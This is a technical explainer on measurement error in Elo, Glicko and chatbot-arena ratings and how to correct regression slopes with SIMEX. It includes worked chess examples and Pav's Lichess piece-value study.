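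Classical error also multiplies the slope by the reliability ratio. Szczecinski simulated 30 players whose true ratings had a standard deviation of 123 points, and rated them by Elo with K = 60. His formula gives a reliability ratio of 0.74 and a second factor of 0.95, which together reduce the slope to 71 per cent of its true size. The slope he fitted to the simulated results was 69 per cent of its true size.

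### Why SIMEX overcorrects Berkson error

*A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that SIMEX was originally a correction for classical additive error. The user has to supply the variance of that error. The noise that SIMEX adds always flattens the slope, whatever kind of error was there before. The extrapolation assumes that the original error flattened the slope in the same way, and makes the estimate steeper to compensate. Berkson error doesn't flatten the slope in a linear regression, so the corrected estimate ends up too steep.

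In the earlier example, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 140 points and the classical noise has a standard deviation of 58. Posterior means of those gaps have a standard deviation of 129, and the true gaps vary around the posterior means with a standard deviation of 54. The slope on the posterior means is already correct at 0.03. If the researcher enters 54 as the noise, even a perfect extrapolation multiplies the slope by 129² / (129² − 54²), and she reports 0.036. Users of Glicko ratings can easily make this mistake, because the site prints a deviation next to every rating and it looks like the number to enter into SIMEX.

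### Using the published standard errors

If the error does look classical, the quickest way to estimate its size is to use the leaderboard's intervals. The researcher converts them to standard errors, squares these and averages the squares over the competitors in her study. Four of the leading Arena models in the earlier snapshot had intervals of ±10, ±5, ±6 and ±3, which give an average noise variance of 11.1. Averaging the standard errors before squaring would give 9.4 and understate the noise variance by 15 per cent. For a gap between two of the models, she doubles the 11.1 if their errors are independent.

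A Glicko deviation needs more care because it measures the spread of the true rating around the posterior mean. With a prior deviation of 350, a deviation of 50 corresponds to a standard error of 50.5 from the results alone, a negligible difference, but a deviation of 200 corresponds to a standard error of 244.

Sites also adapt the system. According to the blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, the chess site Lichess updates ratings after every game instead of processing games in batches as Glickman's method does, and it sets a minimum for the deviation. The deviation shown for a very active player may therefore be that minimum, which the site chose, and not an estimate of the player's uncertainty.

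Published standard errors for arenas usually rest on the assumption that votes are independent. If one visitor casts twenty votes, those votes all reflect the same taste and contain less information than one vote each from twenty visitors, so the published confidence interval is too narrow.

### Working out the noise of an Elo rating from K

For Elo ratings, the researcher can use the step size K, which is public and determines how much a settled rating fluctuates. Szczecinski gives the variance of one player's rating as about

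v = K × s / 2, with s = 400 / ln 10 = 173.7.

He takes the formula from a 2024 paper that he wrote with three co-authors. A rough derivation needs only two quantities. Let p be the player's chance of winning a game. Luck in the result adds about K² × p(1 − p) to the variance of the rating. The game also pulls the rating back toward the truth, because an overrated player scores less than expected. The pull removes a fraction K × p(1 − p) / s of the error, and so about twice that fraction of the variance. The rating has settled when the two balance:

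2 × K × p(1 − p) / s × v = K² × p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves v = Ks/2. It therefore makes little difference whether the games are close or one-sided.

With K = 20, the error in each player's rating has a variance of 1,737, or a standard deviation of about 42 points. If two players' errors are independent, the gap between their ratings has twice that variance, and a standard deviation of √(20 × 173.7), or about 59 points. Szczecinski's paper mistakenly prints 90. Playing more games does not reduce this noise, and even K = 10 would leave about 42 points of it in a gap. In the international chess federation's list of March 2026, neighbours among the top twenty were less than 20 points apart.

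Szczecinski checked the formula on his 30 simulated players, with 200 repetitions. When K varied among 10, 20 and 30, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave 1,762. When K was constant at 60, the formula predicted 5,220 and the simulation gave 5,807, about 11 per cent higher. The derivation drops some terms that grow with K, so the formula is more reliable when K is small.

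The formula applies only once ratings have settled. The influence of the starting value decays with a time constant of 4s/K games, which is about 35 games for K = 20. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two or three time constants, or 70 to 104 games. In the FIFA ranking, 80 per cent of the teams had played fewer matches than one time constant, so the gaps between their ratings were still too small. This makes a slope per rating point too steep, and a noise correction would make it steeper still.

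The formula also assumes that skill stays fixed. The rating of a teenager who improves every month lags behind her true strength, and this lag adds error that Ks/2 does not include.

### Splitting the results in half

A researcher who has the individual votes or games can measure the disagreement directly by splitting them at random into two halves and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each half. The true ratings are the same in both halves, so any difference between the two sets of estimated ratings comes from noise.

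Call the error variance of a rating from the full data v. Half the votes give about twice the variance, 2v, and the errors in the two halves are independent. The variance of the difference between a model's two ratings, A and B, is then

Var(A − B) = 2v + 2v = 4v,

so v is a quarter of the variance of the differences. If the ratings from the two halves differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the full ratings have a standard error of 5. Before comparing them, she has to give both sets the same zero point, for example by subtracting each set's average.

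Better still, she can do the arithmetic on the gaps. For each of her thirty pairs, she calculates the gap in each half and squares the difference between the two. She then averages the squares over the pairs and divides by four. This gives the noise variance of the gaps without assuming that two models' errors are independent. She can repeat this with many random splits and average the results, so that the answer depends less on any one split.

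The correlation between the halves also gives the reliability ratio. If the correlation is r, the ratio for the full data is 2r / (1 + r) by the Spearman–Brown formula. In the frontier illustration, the true variance is 49 and the error variance is 25, so each half has an error variance of 50. The halves correlate at 49/99, or 0.495, and the formula gives 0.66, the same ratio as before.

Dividing by four assumes that halving the data doubles the error variance. This assumption fails for settled Elo ratings, whose variance depends on K and not on the number of games. If the ratings from both halves have settled, their difference has a variance of 2v, so the researcher should divide by two. The assumption also fails for posterior means, because the ratings from both halves are pulled toward the same prior and agree more than the results alone would justify. With very few votes per model, the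 variance may more than double.

How she splits the data also matters. If she splits by vote, a prolific voter ends up in both halves and pushes both sets of ratings in the same direction, which hides that part of the noise. If she splits by voter, it shows up as a difference between the halves. Splitting by prompt does the same for the noise from which questions people happened to ask. If the split by voter shows clearly more noise than the published standard errors imply, the votes are probably not independent and she should use the larger figure.

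### Errors that more votes would not remove

The votes can be used to estimate sampling error, but not systematic error, such as voters' shared preference for confident answers. Systematic error affects ratings from both halves of a split set of votes equally, so the two halves can agree perfectly on a wrong rating.

Correspondence chess players are allowed to use chess engines, and Glickman reports that about 95 per cent of games between top-rated players end in draws. The federation's old Elo system handled draws badly, and top players' ratings stagnated and did not separate stronger players from weaker ones. If these compressed ratings had been computed separately from two random halves of the games, the two sets would probably have matched closely.

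Keogh and White warn that error that depends on the true value can bias a slope in either direction. If arena voters can no longer tell the best models apart, the top scores bunch together and the slope is too steep. If the developers of the strongest models also polish their models' style the most, the scores spread out more than capability does and the slope is too shallow.

A researcher interested in capability can still work out how much a systematic error might matter. In the frontier illustration, the measured ratings have a variance of 74, of which 25 is sampling error. Suppose another 15 comes from the voters' taste for a certain style, and this taste is unrelated to capability or to minutes saved. Capability then accounts for only 34 of the 74, and the reliability ratio drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Correcting her estimated slope of 0.02 would then give 0.044 instead of 0.030.

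The 15 is an assumption that voting data cannot confirm. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* covers the same situation in medicine, where analysts without validation data make the correction with a noise variance taken from the literature or from experts. SIMEX can use an assumed variance in place of an estimated one, so she can run it for several plausible values and report the range of slopes.

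## Running SIMEX step by step

In a linear regression with one noisy predictor, a researcher can correct her slope by dividing it by the reliability ratio. *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* (Cook and Stefanski, 1994) introduced SIMEX, which reaches the same answer by simulation and also works for regressions that have no such formula. To use it, she needs her data, an estimate of the noise variance and any program that can fit her regression.

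### The algorithm

Call the noise variance of the measured gaps σ². The steps are:

1. Regress the outcome on the measured gaps as they are. This gives the uncorrected slope.
2. Choose a few noise multipliers ζ (the Greek letter zeta), usually 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. For each ζ, draw a random number for every gap from a bell curve with mean zero and variance ζσ². Add it to the gap and refit the regression. Repeat this many times with fresh draws and average the slopes.
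4. Plot the averages against ζ, with the uncorrected slope at ζ = 0, and fit a smooth curve to them. This curve is the extrapolant.
5. Follow the curve back to ζ = −1 and read off the corrected slope.

The measured gaps already contain noise with variance σ². The simulated noise is independent of it and has variance ζσ², so the total noise variance is (1 + ζ)σ². At ζ = 1, this is twice the original variance. At ζ = −1, it is zero, so that point represents gaps without noise. Variance can't be negative, so the simulation can't go below ζ = 0, and SIMEX extrapolates the curve from there to ζ = −1.

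The extrapolation can be checked on a squared gap, where the noise variance can also be subtracted directly. Suppose a measured gap is 10 points and its noise variance is 50. Adding noise of variance 50ζ raises the average square from 100 to 100 + 50ζ. This is a straight line, and at ζ = −1 it gives 50, the same answer as direct subtraction. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this result for normally distributed noise and sufficiently smooth functions. They multiply the simulated noise by the square root of −1, which gives it a variance of −σ², and show that this "anti-measurement error", as they call it, on average cancels the bias from the original noise.

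### A worked example

Take the chess example again, where true gaps have a standard deviation of 140 points and the noise has one of 58. Let the true slope be 1, so that every estimate can be read as a share of the truth. With plenty of data and many simulations, the averages settle at these values:

| Multiplier ζ | Total noise variance | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,364 | 0.854 |
| 0.5 | 5,046 | 0.795 |
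| 1 | 6,728 | 0.744 |
| 1.5 | 8,410 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 10,092 | 0.660 |

The first addition of noise lowers the slope by 0.058 and the last lowers it by only 0.040, so the curve is steeper on the left, where the extrapolation happens, than on the right.

A straight line fitted to the five points does not capture the curvature and gives only 0.94 at ζ = −1. The quadratic 0.853 − 0.121ζ + 0.0124ζ² curves in the right direction and gives 0.99. The rational curve a/(b + ζ), with a = 5.83 and b = 6.83, gives 1.

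The rational curve is exact here because it is the attenuation formula in another form. With total noise variance (1 + ζ)σ², the expected slope is

Var(true gap) / (Var(true gap) + (1 + ζ)σ²).

Dividing the top and bottom by σ² turns this into a/(b + ζ), where a is Var(true gap)/σ² and b is a + 1. At ζ = −1 the bottom also equals a, so the fraction equals 1. A different true slope only multiplies the top.

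A pocket calculator is enough to check this. The reciprocals of the five slopes are 1.172, 1.257, 1.343, 1.429 and 1.515, which rise in equal steps of about 0.086. Two steps back from 1.172 is 1.000, which corresponds to a slope of 1.000.

Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll (2003), in *The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models with additive measurement error*, nevertheless make the quadratic the default in their software. The rational curve usually has three coefficients, including a constant added to the fraction, and fitting them to five points is often numerically unstable. If the fit fails, their program issues a warning and switches to the quadratic, which they describe as conservative.

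How much SIMEX undercorrects depends on the noise. In the frontier illustration, where the reliability ratio was 0.66, the quadratic recovers 89 per cent of the true slope and a straight line only 78 per cent. Struppeck (2017), in *Removing Bias*, simulated 500 workers wearing badges that measured their exposure to a toxin inaccurately, with a similar reliability ratio of 0.68. SIMEX with a straight line raised the estimated slope from 2.27 to 2.79, still below the true slope of 3.34. A review, *Simulation Extrapolation Method for Measurement Error*, describes SIMEX as a partial correction, which is accurate for these curves. Stefanski and Cook don't regard a slight undercorrection as a defect, because a fuller correction makes the estimate more variable.

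Logistic regression has no exact curve of this kind, but the rational curve comes close. If the true slope is the chess value of 0.00576, the approximation from Keogh and White gives slopes of 0.840, 0.777, 0.724, 0.677 and 0.636 times the true slope for the same gaps and noise. Extrapolating from these with the rational curve gives a slope within 0.1% of the true one, while the quadratic gives 98% of it.

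Stefanski and Cook also tried the quadratic on real data. They related heart disease in 1,615 men to the logarithm of each man's blood pressure, averaged over two examinations, and estimated the noise from the differences between the two readings. The correction raised the logistic slope from 3.37 to 3.81. A method designed for noisy predictors in logistic regression gave 3.85.

### Multipliers and the number of simulations

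With the usual five multipliers, the quadratic doesn't even need a curve-fitting program. Its value at ζ = −1 is always

3.0 × s₀ − 0.4 × s₀.₅ − 1.8 × s₁ − 1.2 × s₁.₅ + 1.4 × s₂,

where s₀ is the uncorrected slope and the others are the averages at each multiplier. The weights add up to 1, but some of them are large, so random error in the averages gets magnified. If each simulated average is off by a typical 0.001, the corrected slope is off by about 0.0026.

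An example from Hardin and colleagues shows the effect. They generated 100 observations with a true slope of 1 and very little noise, and ran 50 simulations per multiplier, their program's default. The average slope should fall as the multiplier ζ rises, but between ζ = 1.5 and ζ = 2 it rose slightly, from 0.98342 to 0.98346. The corrected slope was 1.0135, while an exact correction of that sample would have given about 1.011. Both are further from the true slope than the uncorrected estimate of 1.0008, because SIMEX removes the average bias across samples, and in this sample chance error had already offset it.

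Fifty simulations are too few for a final result when the researcher can easily run more. Stefanski and Cook got similar results with 1,000 and 4,000 simulations in a test that corrected a function of a single noisy number, though one unlucky data set needed 16,000 before the curve fitted well. A regression with thousands of games needs fewer, because each refit already averages over thousands of random draws. To check whether the number is sufficient, the researcher can run the whole procedure with several random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator), as Struppeck suggests for persuading sceptical managers. If the corrected slope varies between seeds by more than a small fraction of its standard error, the researcher should add simulations.

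The range of multipliers matters less. Stefanski and Cook's tests of it were inconclusive, which they took as a sign that SIMEX is fairly robust to the choice. A wide range makes the quadratic undercorrect more, since it has to fit points far from ζ = −1, where the estimate is read off. In the worked example, stopping at ζ = 1 instead of 2 would raise the quadratic estimate from 0.987 to 0.992, but the narrower range magnifies simulation error more.

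### Ratings with unequal noise

Arena scores have very different standard errors, so the simulated noise for each rating should be based on its own standard error. At ζ = 1, a score with an interval of ±10 gets noise with a standard deviation of 5.1, and a score with an interval of ±3 gets noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a linear regression with one predictor, only the average noise variance affects the slope, so one noise level would be enough for every rating. In a logistic regression, the slope also depends on how the noise is distributed across the gaps.

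It is best to add the noise to the ratings and then recalculate the gaps. A model that appears in five of her thirty pairs has one rating error, which enters all five gaps, and the simulated noise should do the same. (If different models' errors are also correlated with each other, separate draws for each model are not enough.)

In *Deconvolution density estimation with heteroscedastic errors using SIMEX*, Wang, Sun and Fan (2009) gave every observation its own noise variance in this way, though they were estimating the distribution of the true values rather than a slope.

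*Pólya urn model for analysis of football passes* (Yamamoto, 2025) used simulation to generate the added noise because it had no published standard errors. The paper measured how strongly football teams prefer passes they have already made, using only the first half of each match, so teams with few passes had noisier scores. For each team, it simulated another half with the same number of passes and the same estimated preference, scored it, and used the difference between the two scores as the added noise. It ran 100 simulations per multiplier and fitted a quadratic. SIMEX raised the correlation between this preference and passing accuracy from 0.374 to 0.457 in Germany's Bundesliga but barely changed it in England's Premier League, where it went from 0.063 to 0.056.

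If she has the individual votes, she doesn't need to know the noise variance. Devanarayan and Stefanski (2002), in *Empirical simulation extrapolation for measurement error models with replicate measurements*, generate the added noise from differences between repeated measurements of the same thing. Splitting the votes in half and refitting the ratings on each half gives her two measurements of each rating. At ζ = 1 she adds half their difference with a random sign, and at other multipliers she scales that noise by √ζ. Models with noisier ratings automatically get more added noise.

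### Standard errors

The regression program's standard error is for the uncorrected slope and is too small for the corrected one. Stefanski and Cook use the same simulations to get a better standard error for the corrected slope. At each ζ, they average the squared standard errors from the refits and subtract the variance of the slopes across the simulations. They then extrapolate this difference to ζ = −1 and take the square root. The variance across simulations is zero at ζ = 0 and positive at larger ζ, so its extrapolated value at ζ = −1 is negative. Subtracting this negative value increases the standard error. In the heart disease data, the standard error rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

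The alternative is a bootstrap, which resamples the observations with replacement, runs all of SIMEX on the new sample, repeats this a few hundred times and takes the standard deviation of the results. It gave 0.63 for the heart disease data. The bootstrap takes more computing, but not much by current standards. In 2003, Hardin and colleagues ran 199 bootstrap rounds on a logistic regression with 3,145 observations, which required about 40,000 refits and took roughly six minutes.

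Both methods treat the noise variance as known. If it was estimated from a small number of models or votes, the researcher can re-estimate it in every bootstrap round so that the final standard error includes the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Software

For Stata, Hardin and colleagues provide a command that also plots the curves. In R, the usual choice is the simex package, which takes an ordinary fitted linear or logistic regression as its input and is described in *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models* (Lederer and Seibold, 2019). The package's second algorithm is for categories that are sometimes recorded wrongly. Struppeck prints R code for a linear regression in which the simulation takes about ten lines. For ratings, writing the loop by hand makes it easy to add the noise to the ratings before calculating the gaps.

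### What has to be true, and how failures look

SIMEX gives the right slope if the noise variance is right, the error is classical, the noise is unrelated to the outcome and to the other predictors, and the extrapolant has the right shape. Most failures of these conditions are not visible in the plot.

The most likely problem is a wrong noise variance. In the worked example, the noise has a standard deviation of 58. If the researcher assumes 34, the rational curve gives a slope of 0.90 instead of 1, and if she assumes 67 it gives 1.06. The curve fits the averages perfectly in both cases, because the slope has the form a/(b + ζ) whatever amount of noise she adds, so a good fit isn't evidence that she has the right variance. The error grows with the size of the overestimate, and assuming 100 gives 1.51. Without a known true slope to compare against, she can detect the mistake from the result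 only if the assumed noise is so large that it exceeds the total spread of the measured gaps, 151, which makes the corrected slope negative. When theory supplies the true slope, as it does for chess results, a corrected slope clearly above it suggests that the assumed noise is too large or the error isn't classical.

Errors that are not classical usually lead to overcorrection, as with the Berkson error in Glicko ratings. Struppeck gives a formula that covers both kinds and the mixtures between them. With C for the covariance between the true gap and its error, the uncorrected slope is the true slope times

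(Var(true gap) + C) / (Var(true gap) + σ² + 2C).

With C = 0, the error is classical and the slope in the worked example is 0.854. With C = −σ², there is no attenuation. With C = −σ²/2, the uncorrected slope is 0.91, and SIMEX with the correct noise of 58 raises it to 1.10, which is slightly further from the true slope than the uncorrected estimate. The plot doesn't reveal this problem because the averages still fall smoothly as ζ rises. Detecting it requires a check outside SIMEX, which is to regress gaps from new results on the published gaps.

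When noise in the ratings is related to the outcome, it makes effects appear where none exist, and SIMEX enlarges them. Suppose the rating gap has no effect, but the same lucky votes went into both the ratings and the outcome. The uncorrected slope is then above zero, and SIMEX divides it by 0.854, as it would any other slope, making it 17 per cent larger. An effect is suspect if it shrinks sharply when the researcher switches to ratings from an earlier date or from a separate set of votes.

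With several predictors, the noise has to be unrelated to the others as well. If it is, SIMEX repairs all the coefficients together. In the earlier example with release dates, noise in the rating gap made a model appear to save 0.074 minutes for every month by which it was newer, although release dates had no effect. Adding noise makes this false effect grow, to 0.118 at ζ = 1 and 0.148 at ζ = 2. The exact curve through these values passes through zero at ζ = −1. (It is a rational curve with an added constant, which is why the software includes one.)

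SIMEX moves the estimate further from the true value when the errors are correlated with another predictor. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, proved this for linear regression and demonstrated it in a simulation. They predicted house prices by machine learning, used the predictions in a regression, and added a second, exact predictor that had a correlation of 0.3 with the prediction errors. Its true coefficient was 1.0. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.483 over 100 rounds, and SIMEX lowered it to 0.401. Their proof assumes that the error is independent of the noisy predictor's true value, so even an error that is classical by the usual definition can make SIMEX increase the bias.

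Something similar could happen with arena scores. Suppose voters overrate new models because their style is fresh, so errors in the rating gaps have a correlation of 0.3 with differences in release date. Suppose also that release date is unrelated to the true gaps and has no effect of its own on time saved. Then, among pairs with the same measured gap, those with a much newer model tend to have a smaller true gap and so save less time. With the numbers used so far and a slope of 0.03 minutes per rating point, the regression falsely shows 0.045 fewer minutes saved for each month by which a model is newer.

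The simulated noise is unrelated to release dates, so adding it weakens the correlation between measured gaps and dates, and the false loss shrinks to 0.035 at ζ = 2. SIMEX extrapolates this trend backwards and gives a loss of 0.053, which is worse than no correction. The coefficient on the rating gap is within 2 per cent of the truth, so a researcher who looks only at that coefficient would not notice the problem. Yang and colleagues show that this worsening always occurs when the true gaps are unrelated to the other predictor and vary at least as much as the noise. To check for it, she can estimate the gaps again from new results, subtract them from the published gaps, and regress the difference on release date. This check will not reveal the problem if the new voters favour novelty just as much.

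Wang and colleagues concede that the extrapolant's shape is hard to verify in real data, but when it is wrong, different curves give different estimates. The quadratic and rational estimates differ by only 0.01 in the worked example but by 0.11 in the frontier illustration, where the quadratic is clearly inadequate. The researcher can also test her choice of curve on artificial data by generating true gaps and outcomes with a known slope, adding noise like that in her ratings, and checking which curve recovers the slope.

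The simulated noise should also have roughly the same shape as the real noise. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error in Approximately Consistent Methodologies* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) lists normally distributed errors among the conditions under which SIMEX converges on the true value as the data grow. The shape makes little difference in a linear regression, where only the variance matters, but it can matter in a logistic regression for competitors with few results, whose rating errors may be lopsided. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends the method to errors that aren't normally distributed.

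## SIMEX on chess ratings from Lichess

Chess is a convenient test for SIMEX because theory gives the slope in advance. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) applied the method to millions of games from Lichess, a free site that publishes its games with the players' ratings, to estimate how much a knight, a rook or a queen is worth. Comparing results with the pieces left on the board would exaggerate their value, because stronger players tend to win more pieces and also play better afterwards. He therefore controlled for the rating gap in his regressions, and had to correct for the noise in it.

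### A slope of 0.853

He began with standard chess games from 2013 and 2014. He kept a game if each player had at least 50 games in the database over the previous six months or so, a rating of at least 1200, and at least five minutes on the clock. The game also had to end in a normal win, loss or draw, not with a player running out of time. This left 4,106,242 games. He used the players' ratings from before each game.

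Lower-rated players won more often than their ratings predicted. A logistic regression on the rating gap alone, scaled so that calibrated ratings would give a slope of 1, had a slope of 0.853. A 200-point lead was therefore worth about as much as a 171-point lead would be with calibrated ratings. Moving first was worth another 12 points to White.

### Backing the noise out of an assumed slope

Pav estimated the noise by comparing two sets of regressions. The first used artificial data. He shrank the measured gaps slightly, so that adding noise would restore their original spread, and treated the shrunken gaps as the true ones. He then drew random results from the chess formula, which made the true slope exactly 1, added a known amount of noise to the gaps and fitted the regression. He repeated this with different amounts of noise to get a curve of slope against noise.

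For the second set, he added extra noise to the real gaps, as SIMEX does. He plotted the real slopes against the total noise, √(σ₀² + σz²), where σz is the noise he added and σ₀ is the unknown noise already in the gaps. He then tried different values of σ₀ until the two curves matched, at σ₀ = 58 points.

The method assumes that the true slope is 1 and attributes the observed slope's whole shortfall to noise, so it cannot also test whether Lichess ratings are calibrated. The match between the curves is not evidence of calibration either, because SIMEX curves fit well whatever noise variance one assumes. In a linear approximation, ratings with no noise and a true slope of 0.853 would produce the same curve.

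The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed slope. By Keogh and White's approximation for logistic regression, noise of 58 points and a slope of 0.853 imply a standard deviation of about 159 points in the measured gaps. The table keeps that standard deviation fixed and varies the assumed slope. Only the 58-point noise figure is Pav's.

| Assumed true slope | Implied noise in the gap |
|---|---|
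| 1.05 | 65 |
| 1.00 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 48 |
| 0.90 | 35 |
| 0.853 | 0 |

A separate calculation gives some support for a figure near 58. Pav worked out the step size K from how much ratings changed after each game, and found a median of 22.83. The steady-state formula for Elo ratings then gives √(22.83 × 173.7), or 63 points of noise in a rating gap. Draws lower this somewhat because they make results less variable, and he considers 58 entirely consistent with the calculation. So the ratings probably contain about this much noise, but that doesn't establish that the noise caused the whole 15 per cent drop in the slope.

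### Extrapolating several coefficients at once

A regression on piece counts has many coefficients, and noise in the rating gap can affect all of them. Let σ be the total noise in the gap and s the rating slope at that level of noise. Pav fitted the curve

1/s = b₀ + b₂σ² + b₄σ⁴ + b₆σ⁶

and took 1/b₀ as the slope without noise. The first two terms alone would give the usual rational curve. He added the other two because they fitted better.

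For White's advantage w and the value of a knight n, he fitted

w = c₀ + c₁σ²s and n = d₀ + d₁σ²s.

The corrected values are c₀ and d₀. These formulas follow from a linear approximation in which noise lowers the rating slope by an amount proportional to σ²s and changes every other coefficient by a fixed multiple of that amount.

He tested the formulas on simulated games in which he knew the true coefficients. The stronger player was more likely to be a knight ahead, and the rating gaps contained 58 points of noise. Using only regressions with at least that much noise, he extrapolated back to zero:

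| Coefficient | True value | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.55% |
| White's advantage | 15.000 | 15.118 | 0.79% |
| Knight | 45.000 | 45.092 | 0.20% |

The extrapolation works when the noise is classical and the researcher knows its size. Both conditions were true here by construction, so the test can't show whether they hold for Lichess ratings.

### What the correction changed

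To value the pieces, he took one position from a random moment in each game. He dropped very short and very long games, a few with bizarre piece counts, and every position in which the next move was a capture. (A player who has just taken a knight and is about to lose one in return isn't really ahead.) That left 3,008,797 positions. The piece values are in rating points, so a value of 195 for a knight means being a knight ahead helps as much as a 195-point rating advantage.

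| Coefficient | Uncorrected | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| White's advantage | 14.88 | 14.40 |
| Pawn | 69.27 | 67.60 |
| Knight | 196.8 | 195.0 |
| Bishop | 218.0 | 214.0 |
| Rook | 313.6 | 311.0 |
| Queen | 651.8 | 650.0 |

Noise in the ratings made the pieces look slightly too valuable, because being ahead in material was partly a proxy for being the better player. But the correction changed no piece's value by more than 2.5 per cent. The filter for captures mattered far more. Without it, the corrected value of a knight was only 147 points and that of a queen 479. Someone interested only in piece values could have skipped SIMEX and improved the filter instead.

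Pav chose the noise level that makes the corrected rating coefficient 1 in a regression without pieces. With pieces included, the corrected coefficient is 0.94. Pav attributes the difference to positions that are already won or lost, where the players' skill matters less. The coefficient was 1.02 for snapshots from the first third of each game and 0.81 for the last third. Skilled players also win games by winning pieces, and a regression that holds the pieces fixed leaves out that part of skill's effect. Theory no longer determines what the rating coefficient should be once pieces are included, so 0.94 is not evidence for or against the correction.

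### Five noise estimates that disagree

Pav repeated the exercise for four chess variants on the same site, with the same filters. In Chess 960 the pieces start in a shuffled order. In Atomic chess a capture also destroys the pieces around it. In Antichess players try to lose all their pieces, and in Horde White has 36 pawns against Black's normal set of pieces.

| Game | Period | Games | Estimated noise in the gap |
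|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2013–2014 | 4,106,242 | 58 |
| Chess 960 | August 2013 – May 2025 | 2,383,839 | 34 |
| Atomic | January 2015 – May 2025 | 1,981,918 | 33 |
| Antichess | December 2014 – May 2025 | 3,440,433 | 67 |
| Horde | December 2014 – May 2025 | 395,207 | 34 |

He could not explain the differences and called them a cause for concern. He suggested that the Chess 960 figure might be lower because the rating code changed or because the longer period made the estimates more stable.

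Lichess (2019) reported "slight changes" to its code to implement Glicko-2 properly, which it said made ratings more predictive. The changes came after the standard sample and in the middle of the others. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* confirms that the site also lowered its minimum rating deviation over the years. In a forum thread, *Stop lowering the rating deviation minimum!*, a player remembers when the deviation never seemed to fall below 60 and complains that his is now 46.30. A lower deviation makes ratings move less after each game, which reduces noise.

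That may account for some of the drop from 58 to 34, but it can't explain why Antichess has twice as much noise as Horde, because those two samples cover the same years on the same site.

The estimates of 33 and 34 also look too low. The player with the deviation of 46.30 says that a game now moves his rating by six points. If the players are equally rated, that implies K = 12, and the steady-state formula then gives about 46 points of noise in a rating gap. Ratings moved more per game in the earlier years of the samples, so the average noise should have been higher. Draws alone would reduce the noise from 46 to 34 only if nearly half of all games were drawn.

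A more likely explanation is that the true slope isn't exactly 1 in every variant. In the standard sample, lowering the assumed slope from 1 to 0.90 cuts the estimated noise from 58 to 35. Calibration differences of that size could produce most of the disagreement in the table, even if the ratings were equally noisy in all five games.

The estimated piece values are somewhat higher in Chess 960 than in standard chess, with a knight worth 222 points instead of 195. Pav wonders whether the different noise estimates explain this. That seems unlikely, because correcting for the full 58 points of noise changed the knight's value in standard chess by less than two points.

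### Other reasons for a low slope

Players have some choice of opponent, and Pav suggests that some underdogs accept games against higher-rated players because they know their own ratings are too low. The measured gap would then overstate the true gap most often in games that look one-sided. This would lower the slope even if ratings across the site were quite accurate.

Automatic pairing has the opposite effect. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) describes Lichess as pairing random opponents whom it estimates to be similar in ability. If published ratings alone determine the pairs, the error in the rating gap is close to Berkson error. With the 350-point spread of true ratings used earlier, 58 points of noise would then lower the slope only to about 0.97. Noise of that size can explain the slope of 0.853 only if many pairs form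 for reasons unrelated to the published ratings, as when friends play each other.

Pure Berkson error would have to be enormous to produce the observed slope. Pav does not make this calculation, but Glicko's factor g allows it. Setting g equal to 0.853 gives

noise in the gap = 315 × √(1/0.853² − 1) ≈ 193 points,

where 315 is the standard deviation, in rating points, of the luck in a single game. Each player's rating would need an uncertainty of about 136 points. That is far too much for people who had played at least 50 games in the past six months. Two players with deviations of 60, the old minimum according to the forum thread, would have 85 points of noise in the gap and a slope of 0.97. Something other than Berkson error must account for most of the shortfall.

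Ratings can also be too spread out. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation, from October 2007 to August 2010. Players with a 240-point advantage scored about 76 per cent instead of the expected 80, as if they were only 200 points stronger. Multiplying every rating gap by five sixths made the Elo formula fit the results well. He concluded that the system had stretched everyone's rating too far from the average.

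His factor is close to Pav's 0.853, but it has a different interpretation and requires a different correction. If the ratings contain no noise and are only stretched by about a sixth, a researcher estimating how many minutes of preparation go with each published rating point would already have the right slope. If she attributed the low slope in game results to noise and applied SIMEX, she would wrongly raise her estimate by about 17 per cent.

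Results alone don't easily separate noise from stretching. *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018) argues that any uncertainty in ratings makes a simple formula overestimate the favourite. It cites a survey by Glickman in which players rated 200 points ahead scored about 72 per cent instead of the predicted 76. That score corresponds to a lead of 164 points, or 0.82 of the rated lead, which either noise or stretching could explain.

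Later FIDE data favour stretching over noise. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found that favourites with a 200-point advantage had scored only 68 per cent over the previous five years, the score expected from a lead of about 131 points. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60 per cent of the differences in rating. With K = 20, Elo noise in a rating gap has a standard deviation of about 59 points. That could shrink a 200-point lead to 131 only if measured gaps had a standard deviation of about 100 points, but FIDE players often meet opponents rated several hundred points above or below them.

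Sonas mainly blames the formula that sets players' first ratings. Newcomers entered with ratings that were too low, then took points from established players, who became underrated and took points from others in turn. The effect was strongest at the bottom of the list, so the scale stretched downward. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed its ratings on 1 March 2024 to make expected scores match its tables again. Under Sonas's proposal, a player rated 1000 would gain about 400 points and one rated 1500 about 200. Combining data from before and after March 2024 therefore mixes two rating scales.

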